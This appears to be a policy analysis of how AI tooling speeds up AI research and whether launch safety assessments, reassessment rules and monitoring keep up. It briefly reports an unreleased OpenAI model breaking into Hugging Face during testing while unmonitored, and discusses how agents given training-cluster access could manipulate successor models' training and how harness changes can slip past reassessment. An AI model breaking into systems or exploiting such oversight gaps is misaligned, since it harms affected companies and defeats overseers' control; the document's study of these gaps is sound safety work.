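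The share of company A's 2.8-fold rise due to tools has no single correct value, because it depends on whether the tools or the model is added first. If the tools came first, they multiplied output by 1.4 and the model then doubled it. If the model came first, it multiplied output by 1.6 and the tools then multiplied it by 1.75. The geometric average of the two orders gives the tools a factor of about 1.57 and the model about 1.79, which multiply to 2.8. Between releases, the company is already using the new model, so the relevant figure is the 75% gain at company A or the 8% gain at company B, rather than the average.

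The comparison is only fair if the company assigns tasks to the four setups at random. If researchers chose, they would give their hardest problems to the best setup, which would make it look worse than it is. All four setups also need the same budget of tokens and processors. To measure the effect of computation too, the company could run each setup with both a small and a large budget, for eight combinations in all.

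The experiment would not have to be very large. If a researcher's output varies from week to week by about half of its average, detecting a 40% gain with 80% probability takes about 35 researcher-weeks per setup, or 35 researchers each spending one week in each of the four setups. Showing that the tools help the new model more than the old one, as at company A, would take about 160 researcher-weeks per setup, because the difference between two gains is noisier than either gain. A company with several hundred researchers could manage that too, if it were willing to take its best tools away from most of them part of the time.

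In an easier version, the company could save a few hundred past tasks and run all four setups on them without people involved. This would miss gains from faster review or from staff learning to delegate, and the old tools might fail for reasons unrelated to their quality, such as a database that has since moved. It would still be better evidence than either company has published.

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to run related experiments, including a randomised trial of how much extra model capability adds to productivity. They also suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power. Since that is expensive, they propose instead asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

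### Amdahl's law

Suppose the two-by-two test shows that tools make some tasks ten times faster. The effect on the whole project depends on how much of the time those tasks took. Amdahl's law, which originally described computers with several processors, gives the answer. If a share s of the work becomes f times faster and the rest stays the same, then

speed = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/f)

If half of the work becomes ten times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even if that half took no time, the whole would be only twice as fast.

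Suppose the training-recipe experiment takes an hour to work out the idea, three hours to write and debug the code, five hours of training runs and an hour of analysis. Agents that do the coding and analysis ten times faster cut the total from 10 hours to 6.4, a speed-up of about 1.6. The training runs now take up 78% of the time. Making the agents ten times faster again would raise the speed-up only to about 1.7, while a scheduler that finished the runs in four hours instead of five would raise it to almost 1.9. Once coding is fast, routine improvements to internal tools can speed up research more than a better coding agent.

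As Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, the time people needed to review it became the constraint, which the company called an example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time, and computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

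Some of the research work that has been hard to automate may soon be automated. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison of research decisions made by Claude and by human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the human half of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. Such decisions are part of the (1 − s) in the formula, so s would rise if agents reliably took them over.

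Researchers change what they work on when tools improve, but Amdahl's law assumes that they keep doing the same work in the same proportions. When coding takes less time, a researcher can write five versions of an experiment instead of one, or build a small simulation that makes a large run unnecessary. Total output can then rise by more than the law predicts. The extra work is usually worth less than the original work, however, because the researcher skipped it when coding took longer.

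### How much uplift would double the pace?

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires the pace of AI progress to double, so the company needs to estimate how its staff's productivity affects that pace. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, reported that technical staff in a survey estimated their productivity gain from the model at about 4 times. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress through staff productivity would take a gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed, which would mean a gain of about 40 times.

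Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Redwood, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, estimates that a speed-up of about 5 times would be enough, provided "productivity" means serial labour acceleration. To measure that, imagine that everyone at the company could work X times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, but without any AI. The acceleration is the X at which the company would be indifferent between that and its present situation. Redwood contrasts this with three other things that staff might have had in mind:

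- **Parallel labour acceleration:** the company has X times as many people of similar skill and knowledge, again without AI. Redwood considers this much less useful than the same number of people working X times faster.
- **Current work acceleration:** last week's work would have taken X times longer without AI. This can be high even if the work was not worth much. An engineer who makes 20 charts in a day with an agent might have needed two weeks by hand, but without the agent she would have made only the two charts that mattered.
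- **Share of work done by AI:** AI writes, say, 90% of the code. Redwood finds it hard to convert such a figure into a speed-up at all.

Anthropic's automation index is a measure of the last kind. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays looks more like parallel labour, but it would equal hiring three more people for each researcher only if the agents were as good as the staff and needed no supervision.

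Redwood's estimate comes from a simple formula. Let L be the serial labour acceleration and E the growth in computing power for experiments. Then

pace of algorithmic progress = L^0.55 × E^0.45

If staff labour and the number of processors both double, algorithmic progress doubles in pace. If staff work four times as fast with the same processors, its pace rises to about 2.15 times normal. Redwood attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. The overall pace is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times normal. To double the overall pace, algorithmic progress would have to run at 2.5 times its normal pace, which would require staff to work about 5.3 times as fast.

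Redwood is unsure of the exponents and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. The choice makes a large difference:

| Exponent on labour | Labour acceleration needed to double overall progress | Overall pace if labour ran 40 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 times | 9.2 times |
| 0.55 | 5.3 times | 5.4 times |
| 0.3 | 21 times | 2.4 times |

Even with an exponent at the low end of the range, a 40-fold acceleration would more than double the pace, so Redwood's objection does not depend on its favoured exponent. However, Redwood warns that the formula may fail for increases of more than about 30 times. The acceleration needed also depends on how much progress comes from algorithms and how much from training runs. If each contributed half, as in the ninefold example in Anthropic's policy, algorithmic progress would have to triple to double the overall pace,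 and labour would have to speed up about 7.4 times. Redwood reads the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as requiring a speedup of about 8 times.

A stronger defence of Anthropic's position is that the formula has the wrong form. The formula assumes that faster staff can partly make up for a lack of processors, for instance by choosing better experiments or catching bugs before a long run, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that they cannot. Under Amdahl's law, if 55% of the work is labour and the rest is waiting for processors, even infinitely fast staff would speed up algorithmic progress only 2.2 times, less than the 2.5 times needed to double the overall pace. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure how far labour can replace computing power in AI research, and its results were inconclusive.

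The survey is weak support for the figure of 4. Redwood points out that Anthropic published almost no details about it, not even the question. Redwood concedes that if the answers mostly reflect a general feeling about the model, it may be fair to say that the same survey would have to give a figure of 40 before progress doubled. Anthropic had also used a staff survey in a risk report of February 2026, and METR (2026) judged that the earlier survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's reasons included the small sample, the framing and earlier research showing that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before research is fully automated. Other surveys give lower figures. In one by METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

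Redwood guesses, with low confidence, that Anthropic's serial labour acceleration is about 1.55, and about 1.75 for research engineering alone. In its formula, 1.55 makes overall AI progress about 18% faster. That would be the combined effect of the models, the tools and the way people use them, so the part due to tools built since the last release should be smaller. If a better harness raised labour acceleration from 1.55 to 1.75 across the whole company, the total speedup would rise to about 24%. That would be valuable to a company in a close race, but far from a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

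A faster overall pace of AI progress also wouldn't show how much better tools speed up research. Some people took the jump in capability from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, only two months later, as a sign that AI was already speeding up AI research. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this was a single data point and that an unusually large increase in training computation might explain it.

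### Does faster research lead to still faster research?

So far the question has been how much AI speeds up research at one moment. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the gains can feed on themselves. Better models help to find better algorithms, which make the next models better still. They call the result a self-sustaining acceleration if progress keeps getting faster with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. In their model this happens when

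r × e × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The second term, e, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The last term, c, is the number of index points gained per unit of growth in algorithmic efficiency.

The paper takes r to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It estimates c at 6.5 by comparing models' scores with their training computation, so ten times as much computation goes with about 15 more points. The condition is then e > 1/6.5, or more than about 15% more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity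 by more than about 15%.

To estimate the observed value, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with Claude Code in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. They note that in February 2025 it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all, and mention an influential trial that found it slowed them down. If the whole 4-fold gain from the Mythos survey arose over those 16 points, each point brought a gain of about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues consider the 4-fold figure an overestimate and conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is not under way, though the returns appear to be rising.

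Nine per cent is an average, and the recent value could be much higher. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each early point would have added 6% and each late one 19%, which is above the threshold. But the survey covered people's work, and research effort also includes processors. If a 4-fold gain for staff raises research effort only 2.15-fold, as in Redwood's formula, the average drops to about 5% per point.

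The threshold is no more certain, because it depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at small scale, to 10-fold a year, for all stages together. With 10-fold progress and the same growth in research effort, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7%, below the 9% they take as the observed value. If research effort has grown faster than they assume because companies now run so many agents, r would be smaller and the threshold higher. They had no data on how much companies spend on running those agents. Toner and colleagues found a wider lack of data, with nearly all the evidence on automated AI research coming from patchy, voluntary disclosures by the companies.

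This calculation attributes the whole productivity gain to the models, but some of it may come from better tools. Claude Code was new in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers have since built a great deal around it. If tooling and wider use account for a factor of 2 in the fourfold gain, each point of model capability added only about 4%. The feedback loop through new models would then be weaker than the calculation suggests. But there would also be a second loop, in which agents improve the tools and the tools make the agents more productive, and it could continue without a new training run.

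Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as in elicitation and in making models cheaper to run. The automated harness searches of 2026 fit that description, since a program scores each new harness within hours. New model architectures take many more resources to check. AI may therefore speed up tooling before it speeds up the work on new weights.

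Progress in one part of the system can run out, though. In one of the paper's examples, a system has two necessary processes whose costs add up, and AI improves only one of them. If the two start out equally expensive and AI cuts the cost of one by a factor of ten, the total cost falls by a factor of 1.8, as in Amdahl's law. Further work on the same process can never cut the total in half. The paper calls such episodes growth spurts. They can also end at a natural ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. A fixed model sets a similar ceiling for its harness. After the agents have eliminated crashes, waiting and forgotten results, further gains would have to come from solving problems that the model cannot solve in any harness.

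## Do safety assessments made at a model's launch cover later gains from tooling?

Launch tests measure what a model can do in the harness that evaluators gave it at the time. The result can stay valid as the tools improve if evaluators leave a margin between the score and the threshold wide enough to absorb later gains. Alternatively, the company can require a new assessment after a set time or when something around the model changes. Anthropic put a numerical margin in its first policy but removed it a year later because it could not reliably predict how large the margin should be. Under its current policy, a better harness on an unchanged model may not appear in a public assessment for about seven months.

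### Leaving room for better tools

An allowance for later gains should cover only improvements that evaluators could not have made themselves. If they skip an easy technique, such as letting the model reason before it answers, the company's engineers may use up the allowance on the first day. Evaluators must therefore elicit the model's capabilities carefully before they estimate future gains.

Suppose a framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model can complete 60% of a set of AI research tasks. At launch, a new model completes 40% in the best harness the evaluators can build. They look back at three earlier models whose weights stayed fixed while engineers improved the tools for six months. The odds of success rose by a factor of 1.5 for one model, 2 for another and 3 for the last. The new model's odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67, so these invented figures give the following projections:

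| Growth in the odds over six months | Projected success rate |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 50% |
| 2 times | 57% |
| 3 times | 67% |

Only the largest gain, which triples the odds of success, takes the model over the 60% threshold. To guard against a gain of that size, evaluators can set a lower threshold at launch. A success rate of 60% means odds of 1.5, and a third of that is 0.5, or a success rate of 33%. Any model that scored above 33% at launch would then need the stronger safeguards.

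The launch limit depends heavily on the factor the evaluators choose. Published comparisons between harnesses range from no detectable gain to a factor of nearly 5 on machine-learning tasks, and more on puzzle games. Even without the puzzle games, that range would put the limit anywhere between 23% and 60%. If the limit is too low, the company pays for safeguards on models that would never have crossed the threshold, and if it is too high, some models cross the threshold unnoticed.

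The margin also shrinks as the tools improve. A threefold allowance lasts about eleven and a half months if engineers raise the odds by 10% a month, and six months if they raise them by 20% a month. An allowance therefore needs an expiry date, and someone has to keep measuring how fast the tools are improving.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in scale between a tested model and the next threshold. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged in a review that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. It had relied on observation and rough estimates. The company considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but thought it might need quantitative predictions later.

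According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in October 2024 the company dropped the sixfold buffer and a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation. It instead required evaluators to match the effort they expected from potential adversaries, and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results.

Matching an adversary's effort makes sense for a weapons threshold, where the worry is what an outsider might do with the model. For AI research, the people most likely to improve on the launch result are the company's own engineers, who have months to work, many processors and every internal tool. An evaluator who allows only for what an outsider could build will probably set the margin too low.

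### How far more computation moves a score

Evaluators can measure one kind of later gain at launch by giving the model much more inference compute than usual, which is the computation it uses while working on a task rather than during training. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this kind done for the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. The main experiment covered Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4.

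All six models worked in the same simple ReAct harness, and each made ten attempts at every task. The harness compacted the context whenever it grew past 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, but a separate model stopped the attempt after three or more equivalent answers in a row. In half of the attempts, the model learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it learned only that the harness had saved the answer.

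The table shows scores at the largest budget that published evaluations typically use and at the study's limit. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, because the budgets grew by very different amounts.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
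| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |

On TerminalBench, the score rose by 1.3 points when the budget grew by only 37%. Relative to the budget increase, that is almost as steep as the rise on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. An evaluator who saw only the 1.3 points might wrongly conclude that more computation would not help. The rate is uncertain because it comes from such a narrow range of budgets, and the curve could flatten soon afterwards. Scores on the software repairs in SWE-Bench Pro are closer to a real plateau, at least with this harness. Scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, barely changed even when the budget grew from 16,000 tokens to 10 million.

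The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems, so an average gain of 11.7 points amounts to about one and a half problems.

An allowance based on older models would probably be too small for the newest ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks on every test in this part of the analysis, and did so more consistently on most of them. A test with a small fixed budget would miss part of this improvement, and may miss more with each generation. On a separate set of cybersecurity challenges, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

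Letting a model submit more than one answer raised success rates even where a bigger budget did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the success rate rose by 14.4 points between the first submission and the last. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, compared with 9.3 when it did not. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, even in attempts where the model could not tell which one was correct. When they scored only the first or last submission in those attempts, success rates fell on most tests.

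A company whose agents can check their own experiments automatically is closer to the condition with feedback than a company whose agents can't. If engineers build better checks after launch, they move the same model closer to that condition. The difference between the conditions with and without feedback was about 16 points on Humanity's Last Exam.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report how a score changes with computation instead of giving a single number. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, draws such a curve by running the model only once, with a large budget, and working out from the record which tasks it would have finished under smaller ones. Success rose with the budget on Cybench, a test of offensive skills, but did not meaningfully improve on a defensive test called BOTS v1, where Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the highest score at a lower cost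 than some lower-scoring runs. One margin would therefore not suit every task, even within computer security.

If a model's score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the launch score is not the model's limit. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the model has reached its limit, because it might start improving again in a different harness. McFadyen and colleagues kept their methods deliberately simple and describe their results as a lower bound on what general techniques can get from a model.

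### What a margin cannot cover

Nobody knows what the best harness engineers build for a model over the next six months will be. Evaluators can test the model with several existing harnesses and take the highest score, but a later gain may come from something nobody thought to try. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzle games by changing two settings, and a jump that large would have been hard to predict from past averages.

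Outside evaluators can give a model a terminal and a web browser, but they cannot easily give it a company's private tools and data, such as its job launcher, evaluation pipeline and records of old experiments. Their scores for AI research therefore leave out much of what makes the model useful inside the company, and the evaluators have no good way to estimate how much.

A reviewer with access to a company's unpublished evidence can assess what the company has already achieved with its tools, but forecasting the next six months is still a matter of judgement. For its review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, METR received a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published review, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material.

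The company could also survey the people who build the tools, asking, for example, whether the model could do a junior researcher's job after three more months of work on the harness. Engineers know which problems they are about to fix, and no benchmark contains that information. But a small survey can rule out very little. If 20 people answer and all say no, the share of the whole staff who would say yes could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The staff could also all be wrong, which was part of METR's objection to an earlier Anthropic survey.

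By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed the AI research threshold, even before any later gains from tooling. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic had met the same difficulty with Opus 4.5. When it released that model, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

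A company can roughly allow for later gains from tooling by acting as though a model has already crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's policy required a written case about the dangers of misaligned models, meaning models that pursue harmful goals of their own, once a model crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote a report of this kind before it believed any model had done so. A company that acts this early doesn't need to know whether a better harness would take the model over the threshold. However, this approach requires extra work and covers only the safeguards that the company chooses to adopt early.

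### Rules that reopen an assessment

Anthropic's older policies required reassessment after a model's launch, and the first version called for new evaluations every three months. According to Anthropic's review of that year, it completed one round three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation. The company also found that the short interval led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and developing better methods. This is a serious objection to frequent reassessment, since a rushed test with poor elicitation can be more misleading than a good one that is a few months old.

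The October 2024 version lengthened the interval, calling for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or "six months of accumulated post-training enhancements". A better harness would not set off a trigger based only on computing power. The enhancements condition seems to include new tools as well as extra training, so it could have prompted a new assessment of a model whose weights had not changed.

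Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the current text contains no trigger of that kind. The company now publishes three types of assessment:

- **System cards** accompany new models.
- **Risk Reports** appear every three to six months, whether or not there has been a release. Each one covers Anthropic's "models and actions as of a given coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication.
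- **Off-cycle analyses** cover individual models between Risk Reports. Anthropic must publish one when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that it has an internally deployed model with significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

Anthropic refined its approach to off-cycle analyses in version 3.3, in May 2026. It introduced the coverage date in version 3.4, in July, because it wanted its Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards without having to rewrite them for every late change.

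The 30-day rule is the one most likely to catch a gain from tooling between reports, but how far it does depends on what counts as a model. Under Anthropic's wording, the rule applies only if an internal model's risks "significantly exceed those of all models for which we have publicly analyzed such risks". On a narrow reading, a new harness can't trigger the rule for a model that already has a system card, because that model's risks have already been analyzed. On a broader reading, a model's risks include those from how the company uses it, and the public analysis covered only the earlier use. The broader reading fits the rule's purpose better, but the wording allows either.

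Small changes count under the broader reading because the comparison is with the last public analysis, so their effects accumulate. For example, eight harness changes that each raise research output by 8% would together raise it by 85%.

The 30 days start when the company determines that the risks have grown, which may be some time after they actually grew. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, Anthropic acknowledged in a filing for investors that it had not always immediately recognised a significant acceleration in model development, and might fail to do so in future. If the company takes two months to notice the effect of a new harness, it can publish its analysis three months after the change and still meet the deadline.

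The threshold for AI research makes some allowance for later gains, because an *expected* doubling of the pace of progress is enough to meet it. This led to different conclusions on consecutive days in November 2026. Zinner reports that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models.

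Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the system card would not have learned that the company was about to report meeting the threshold. Anthropic could in principle also apply the word "expect" to better tools for its existing model, although its statement to investors did not mention them specifically.

Reopening an assessment does not necessarily stop anything. GovAI explains that at the automated research threshold, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work, but says these goals are not hard commitments. Stricter duties depend on a conclusion about a particular model. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the public version leaves out important information. It is unclear whether a determination based on future models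 would trigger this duty before any current model crosses the threshold.

OpenAI has recently put more weight on monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI's new monitoring checks every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, which requires about 20% more computation. Since 7 August it has applied to all work in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools.

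This kind of monitoring has an advantage over a test at launch because it continues when engineers change the harness. But it is meant to detect dangerous behaviour, so a harness that doubled the pace of research without any agent misbehaving would raise no alert. It also depends on an earlier judgement about which models need monitoring. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what that model could do.

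Other companies' frameworks, and the laws in California, New York and the European Union, set their own conditions for a new assessment. Anthropic handles legal requirements such as California's SB 53 in compliance documents separate from its voluntary policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that its "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, the voluntary policy matters more than the compliance framework for tools that only Anthropic's staff can use.

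### A new harness six weeks after launch

Suppose a company releases a model on 1 March with a system card based on tests of a single agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions cannot affect other systems. On 12 April, engineers connect the model, its weights unchanged, to a new harness in which a main agent directs 200 others. They also let the agents start jobs on the training cluster, the processors the company is using to build its next model. Until then, a person had approved every job.

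The agents can now run far more experiments, so the company may get more research out of the same model. They can also affect how the company trains its next model. Another threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns misaligned AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets". The policy gives the example of a system that manipulates the training of its successors. A change in permissions can therefore bring a model closer to this threshold even if the model gets no better at any task.

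The table shows what each rule would require if it applied to this company. For the older versions of Anthropic's policy, it assumes that time is counted from launch. For Risk Reports, it assumes the slowest case, in which the last coverage date was 11 April, the day before the change.

| Rule | What reopens the assessment | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first policy, 2023 | Three months since the last evaluations | Run new evaluations by 1 June |
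| Anthropic's policy, October 2024 | Six months of accumulated enhancements | Run a new assessment by 1 September |
| Current policy: system card | A new model | Nothing |
| Current policy: off-cycle analysis of a public model | Public deployment of a significantly more capable model | Nothing |
| Current policy: off-cycle analysis of an internal model | A determination that its risks are significantly greater than those already analysed | On the broad reading, publish within 30 days of the determination; on the narrow reading, nothing |
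| Current policy: Risk Report | Three to six months since the last report | Cover the new arrangement by 11 November |
| Current policy: safeguards described in the last Risk Report | A noteworthy change in practice | Keep to the description, or track and report the change |
| OpenAI's monitoring, August 2026 | Any use of tools by Astra | If the model were Astra, monitor the agents from the first day |

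The November date follows from the two time limits. The company has until 11 May to publish a report with a coverage date of 11 April, and then up to six months to publish the next one. If the coverage date had been 13 April, the new harness would have been in a report within weeks. The delay is therefore largely a matter of luck, unless the company chooses to include later information, which the policy allows.

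A Risk Report would not necessarily contain new tests of the harness either. Anthropic's policy requires evaluations of every model the report covers and any other considerations relevant to the analysis, but it doesn't specify which harness the evaluators should use. A company could repeat the March results and describe the new harness in a paragraph, although that would be hard to defend as a full analysis if the agents were running the training cluster.

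The rule about safeguards could apply as soon as the engineers change the permissions. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company must either continue to follow the description or track and report the change. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. If the last report stated that a person approves every job on the training cluster, the engineers could not remove that step in April unless the change was tracked and reported. The rule would not cover the removal if the report had never mentioned the approvals.

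The amount of detail in these reports therefore affects how well they cover later changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on sandboxes for internal use, classifiers that block actions, reviews of code changes and monitoring of staff use. Employees and outside reviewers can compare each specific description with the tools the company uses later. Under the policy, at least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. The engineers who build the harness are the most likely to notice when a description is no longer true.

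The rule would work differently if the 200 agents used an unreleased model. Risk Reports cover an internal model only when it poses significantly greater risks than models in earlier reports, but any internal model that the company is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" always counts as posing such risks. A new harness could therefore bring a model under the rule without changing its weights. The condition is narrow, though, because the company could argue that the research is not fully autonomous if a researcher approves the agents' plan each morning.

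A company could close much of the gap by combining an allowance with regular measurement. For the model that completed 40% of the research tasks at launch, allowing for a doubling of the odds would bring the score to 57%. Every month, the company could run the same weights on the same tasks in its researchers' current harness. If the score reached 50%, it would carry out a full assessment before the allowance was used up. With 200 tasks, a rise from 40% to 50% is about twice the standard error of the difference between two independent runs, so chance alone would seldom produce it. Running each task several times would make the measurement more precise.

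An automatic monthly check, with a full assessment only when the score changed, would answer Anthropic's objection to the three-month cycle. The check would fail if the agents learned the tasks from the company's own records, so the evaluators would have to keep the tasks hidden. It would also reveal little about access to the training cluster, which agents can gain without scoring any higher. For access, it would be enough for someone outside the engineering team to review any new permission to start training runs, change evaluations or read model weights before it takes effect. Anthropic already has a review process before it deploys models internally, which the August report covers, and the same reviewers could handle major changes in what a model can access.

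Outside review takes even longer. On 5 November, METR published its findings on Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 16 weeks earlier, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 by then. If a review of the November report in the example also appeared 16 weeks after the report's coverage date, an outside judgement on the April harness could arrive almost a year after the engineers switched it on. They would probably have replaced both the harness and the model by that time.

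## What should be assessed: the model, the system, the company or a period of time?

Anthropic's two verdicts in November 2026 were about different things. In its system card of 9 November, the company found that one model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold for automated AI research. Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are variants of one underlying model, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In its share filing of 10 November, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic reported that its research as a whole had met the threshold, in a passage that Zinner quotes.

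Anthropic first filed on 26 October. On 2 November it wrote in the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it reported that it had met the threshold, and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. On 12 November, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

So the public learned this through a share sale rather than through the safety policy. Companies are liable under US securities law for material misstatements and omissions in a registration statement, so their lawyers have reason to include a finding about the whole company and to list every risk they can think of. The determination may therefore be more cautious than what Anthropic's researchers would write in a scientific paper.

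The threshold can apply to a single model or to a period of time. Evaluators can assess whether a single model could replace the research staff, and Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was not close to doing so. To tell whether the pace of progress has doubled, the company needs a series of models and the dates on which it finished them.

The four serious candidates for assessment are a model, a model with its harness, a company's research process, and a fixed period of time.

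### A model before launch

A model is convenient to test because its weights stay the same throughout testing. The company can also act on the results before launch. If the tests go badly, it can delay the launch, restrict who gets access or add safeguards first. Assessments of a system, a company or a period of time have no equally obvious point at which to intervene.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy relied on tests of the model. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the large language models of September 2023 as essentially chat interfaces. At that time, testing the model meant testing nearly everything customers would use. Models can now browse the web, run code and take many steps without a person, so the same weights can be part of very different systems.

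A judgement about one model often depends on an earlier judgement about another. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the AI research threshold. It described the model's research abilities as comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5 and said the model was not close to replacing the company's scientists and engineers. Comparing a new model with an older one saves a lot of testing. But if better tools have made the older model more useful since it was assessed, that assessment is out of date, and both models may be more capable than it found, even if they are equal to each other.

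Assessing models at launch can also be too late. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that unreleased models were behind the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. METR calls them Models 2, 3 and 4, and their training runs finished in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. If assessment were required only at release, none of the three would be covered until Anthropic released it.

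The obvious fix is to test models before serious internal use instead of before launch. Anthropic already reviews models before deploying them internally, so it has a point at which to run the test. This change would keep the main advantages of model testing, and Model 2 would have been tested during the summer. But it would still assess each model separately, and an episode at OpenAI shows why that is a problem for any rule about the speed of research.

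### Restricting one model out of several

OpenAI restricted its researchers' use of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 while it strengthened its security controls. According to the company's figures, other models took up about 85% of the computation that Astra lost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers had been using 100 units of computation a day on Astra and the restriction cut that by 60. Use of other models would rise by 51 units, so the company's total would fall by only 9, but someone who tracked Astra alone would see a 60% cut.

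However, the other models may have done less useful work with each unit of computation. If they did 70% as much as Astra, their 51 units would do the work of about 36 of Astra's, and the company would lose 40% of the work that the restriction displaced, not 15%. OpenAI's figure does not show how much weaker the substitutes were. It may also overstate how useful they were, since researchers with computation available may use it on whatever model they can, including for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. The figure also comes from one episode at one company, over a few weeks.

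How much this counts against model-by-model rules depends on what a rule is for. If OpenAI wants to stop Astra from breaking into another company's servers, restricting Astra works even if all of Astra's computation moves to a model that lacks the skill. OpenAI imposed the August restriction for this kind of reason, so the substitution was not a failure of its policy. A rule meant to slow research works less well, because the research continues with the remaining models. Anthropic's 14-day wait for new frontier models has the same weakness, because researchers can give more work to the previous model during the wait.

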